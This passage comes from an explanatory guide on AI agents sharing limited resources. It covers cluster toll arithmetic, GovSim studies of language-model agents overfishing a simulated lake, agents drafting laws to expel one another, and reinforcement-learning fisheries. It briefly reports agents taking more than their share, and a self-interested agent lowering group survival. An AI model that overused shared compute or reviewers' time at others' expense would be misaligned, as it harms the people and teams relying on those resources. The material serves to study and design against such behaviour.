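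1 − X/1000 = x/1000.

If all five agents are identical, X = 5x, so 6x = 1,000 and each uses about 167 hours. Total use is 833 hours, and the five gain only 139 points between them. This is an equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own use.

The total gain, X(1 − X/1000), is highest when X is 500. Each agent then uses 100 hours and gains 50 points, compared with 28 in the equilibrium. But self-interested agents won't stay there, because if four of them use 100 hours each, the fifth does best by using 300. Its gain rises from 50 to 90, while each of the others' gains drops to 30.

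A toll can correct this. When the other four agents use 400 hours between them, one extra hour costs them 400/1000 = 0.4 points. If the team subtracts 0.4 points from an agent's reward for each hour it uses, the agent stops when

1 − X/1000 − 0.4 = x/1000,

which gives 100 hours each and a total gain of 250. After the toll, each agent's reward is only 10 points. Human users might object to that, but for a learned agent the toll is only a subtraction during training, and the team still gets all 250 points' worth of work.

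The right toll depends on the load, unlike the flat price in "Charging an agent for the resources it uses". The toll is 0.25 when two agents are running and zero when only one is.

These figures assume that the agents are identical and have learned how their own use affects their reward, that value falls linearly as use rises, and that today's use doesn't affect tomorrow's supply. They also assume that the reward reflects delay. If the score depends only on passed tests and not on waiting time, an hour earns a full point however crowded the cluster is. The agents then use all 1,000 hours, and the true gain is zero. A toll of 0.4 doesn't change their use, because each hour still earns 0.6. A fixed toll above 1 would stop them from using the cluster.

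### A lake that remembers last month

Suppose the five agents share a lake that holds 100 fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to 100. The table shows the number of fish at the start of each month.

| Month | Each agent takes 10 | Each agent takes 12 | Four take 10 and one takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 88 |
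| 4 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At 10 fish each, the agents can keep fishing forever. At 12 each, they empty the lake in the third month. If only one agent takes two extra fish, they still empty it in the fifth month.

On the cluster, the greedy agent profits at the others' expense. On the lake, it catches at most 60 fish in a year, but would have caught 120 if every agent had held back. An agent that values later catches therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, but only if it expects the others to do the same.

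Compute and reviewers' hours are capacities, so they fit the cluster model. Reviewers' skill is more like the lake, though it recovers far more slowly than fish that double every month. Reviewers' attention is somewhere between the cluster and the lake.

A team can learn more by trial and error when it can correct its mistakes quickly. A badly chosen toll on a shared computing cluster wastes a day's computing, and the team can adjust it the next morning, but a loss of reviewers' skill takes longer to correct.

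### Language models that share a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim around this lake. Each month, five copies of a language model privately choose how much to catch. The program then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The stock collapses if it falls below 5, and a run survives if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

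The researchers ran each model five times in each scenario. These are some of the results, all from models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Runs that survived | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 20.0 |

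Most of the weaker models took everything in the first month or two. That gave each agent about 20 units in total, a sixth of what it could have had. Since the collapse lowered the agents' own catch, it was a mistake rather than proxy gaming. In separate tests, the models that more often chose a sustainable catch on their own also lasted longer in GovSim, although even the best model chose one at most 30% of the time.

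Among the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse was about 22% higher when the agents couldn't communicate. When an agent instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It warned each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months and each agent's total by 29 units. But the prompt also gave agents the safe amount, which many of them miscalculated on their own, so the improvement may owe more to the number than to the moral reasoning.

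### Later models and mixed groups

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake scenario with three runs per set-up. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. The lake was the easiest of the three scenarios in the original study, so this doesn't mean that the older models had improved. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the universalisation prompt and reached the maximum catch with it. Yet it survived without the prompt in a version where agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house, which Curvo and colleagues describe as arithmetically equivalent. A model's result on one description of a shared resource is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

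They then mixed strong and weak models. All three runs survived with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, but only one survived with three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents, and none survived with two and three. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent also failed every time, after 3.7 months on average.

GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after the others objected, but it had already damaged the stock. If one of five agents takes 20 fish from a lake of 100 in the first month and the others take 10 each, 40 remain, which double to 80. If all five then agree to take the usual 10 each, the stock falls from 80 to 60 to 20, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. For the stock to recover, they have to take less than the 10 each that would have been safe at the start. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents sometimes cut their catch below their usual share.

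In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran the lake scenario with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They told the agents how the agents regarded each other, such as whether they trusted each other. In groups of three, agents behaved clearly more sustainably with entirely friendly relations than with entirely hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, friendly descriptions helped some models and hurt others compared with saying nothing about relations. Even describing the relations as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. An operator who adds such a description to an agent's instructions therefore needs to test the new instructions against the original ones.

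### Rules that agents write themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a version in which agents can also make laws. Each agent needs seven fish a round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings can't cover them. After the agents discuss the catch, an agent may propose a law, written as a short computer program, that can limit catches, move savings or expel a member. Software tests the law and reports its effects, then the agents vote. Any law that wins a majority stays in force.

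Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each in every condition. The lake either stayed at its full capacity of 100 or shrank during the game. A run counted as intact if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if the group had expelled someone.

| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end | Fish that five agents need | Intact runs without laws | Intact runs with laws |
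|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Insufficient | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the tight lake, all five agents can survive only if they use the early surplus to cover the later shortage. Laws seem to have helped on the abundant lake, but the difference isn't statistically significant after Rehm's correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.211). The survival rates without laws aren't comparable with those from 2024 because agents in the original game didn't need a minimum catch.

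On the insufficient lake, expelling one agent would have reduced demand to 28 fish, exactly what the lake could regrow by the end. The agents often drafted laws to expel an agent but rarely passed them. Of the 2,171 laws they proposed across all three lakes, 16.9% had a test report listing an agent to be expelled. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits.

Some of the rejected laws were not sensible ways to save the resource. On the insufficient lake, 91 of the 118 laws that named someone would have expelled two or more agents. Only one of those 91 passed, in the only run on that lake that stayed intact.

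Rehm also put one expulsion law to many separate votes. When the test report named the agent who would be expelled, 8.3% of votes approved the law. When the expulsion would take effect only in a later round, so that the report named nobody, 54.7% approved it. Showing voters the full program lowered approval to 4.2% and 35.4%, respectively. Most voters mentioned the delayed expulsion in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

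Voting explains only part of the failure. When one agent could enact laws without a majority, 15.0% of runs on the insufficient lake stayed intact, not significantly more than the 2.5% when laws needed a majority. Giving the models more time to reason raised the figure to 27.5%, and every intact run relied on expelling agents. A starting reserve of 100 fish also raised it to 27.5%, but all five agents remained in ten of those eleven intact runs.

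On a computer cluster, expelling an agent may only mean stopping its job. The cluster's operators can decide this themselves, and the result with the reserve suggests that they should keep some spare capacity so that they rarely have to stop one.

### Learners that cannot see the stock

The agents in GovSim know from their instructions that the resource exists and how it regrows, and they are not trained on a proxy that omits it. The results therefore show how well agents can manage a shared resource they have been told about, but not what an agent will learn to do when its score doesn't measure the resource. A model could do well in GovSim and still waste the engineers' machine-hours after being trained on the number of tests passed.

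In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents independently in a shared environment that each agent could only partly observe, and examined how sustainable harvesting relates to exclusion and inequality.

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery and rewarded each for its own catch. An agent could see only its own last effort and reward, not the stock, the size of the group or what the others did. When the stock is small, the fish left after each catch multiply by about 2.7 at each step. The fishery can therefore survive everyone fishing at full effort only if together they catch less than about 63% of the stock each time.

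Small groups learned some restraint. In one setting, four agents each settled at about 40% of full effort. Groups of 32 and 64 agents did not learn restraint, and they emptied the fishery in every setting where full effort could empty it.

Danassis and colleagues then let the agents see a repeating sequence of numbers, which carried no information about the fish but served as a common clock. With it, four agents learned to fish in pairs on alternate turns. Two agents with a three-step clock took one turn each and let the stock recover on the third. Across group sizes, the clock widened the range of conditions in which the stock survived by 46% on average, but groups of 64 still emptied the scarcer fisheries. Agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, found no sustainable policy with or without the clock.

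Even this stock was partly observable, because smaller stocks gave smaller catches and a collapse ended the run. Overfishing therefore eventually lowered an agent's own reward. A coding agent's score does not fall when an engineer misses a release, so that agent has even less opportunity to learn restraint.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) provides a simpler test of how an agent's skill affects a shared stock. A single agent lives on a five-by-five grid and earns points by eating. In one version the food never runs out. In the other it regrows, but more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone.

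| Agent | Score with endless food | Score with food that can run out |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.85 | 9.04 |
| Three versions of the DQN learning algorithm | 19.9 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini (one trial) | 19.95 | 1.05 |

Training made the DQN agents very good at finding food, which appears to be why they did so badly when the food could run out. The random agent took so long to find its first meal that the food had time to spread across the grid. Versions of two other learning algorithms also scored below random movement when food could run out. As in GovSim, the agents were hurting their own score, so this was also a mistake rather than gaming.

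Adding the missing term to the score may not be enough. Another of Pihlakas's tests measures homeostasis by penalising an agent for eating too much as well as too little. The trained agents scored between −90.7 and −92.4, about the same as random movement, while simple hand-written rules scored 8.2. In a food-sharing test, two agents earned points for letting each other eat. The trained agents again did about as badly as random ones when the layouts changed, while GPT-4o-mini scored 11.4 and the hand-written rules scored 41.5.

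### Tolls, quotas and agreed rules

A team can try to protect a shared resource by charging for it, capping its use, or leaving the agents to coordinate. Each method requires different information and a different enforcer.

| Method | What someone must observe | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Toll | Each agent's use, and the cost of an extra unit to everyone else | Whoever calculates the reward, and only if the agents have learned to respond to it |
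| Quota | Each agent's use, and the total that the resource can bear | A scheduler (see "Capping and isolating the use of compute") |
| Limit that agents agree on | The other agents' use and the state of the resource | The agents, unless a program carries out their rules |
| Turns set by a common clock | The time | Nobody, so an agent can break its turn |

A toll requires the most knowledge to set, but it still works well when the number of agents changes. The next table shows the total gain in the cluster model, out of a possible 250, if the team sets its controls for five agents and never adjusts them.

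| Agents running | No control | Quota of 100 hours each | Toll of 0.4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 222 | 160 | 240 |
| 5 | 139 | 250 | 250 |
| 10 | 83 | 83 | 248 |

With two agents, the fixed quota leaves too much of the cluster idle. With ten, it has no effect, because each agent would use only 91 hours anyway. A scheduler that caps total use at 500 hours and divides those hours equally among the running agents would reach 250 in all three cases.

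That shared cap also works when the score ignores delay and the toll fails. It is the safer first step for the software team, which can add a toll later if some agents' work proves more valuable than others'. The team can also assign each agent its own time slots for large test runs and have the scheduler enforce them, so that the agents don't have to learn to take turns.

A limit on how much can be taken from a stock has to change with the size of the stock. Catching 50 fish a month is safe when the lake holds 100 fish, but it empties the lake within three months when the lake holds 80.
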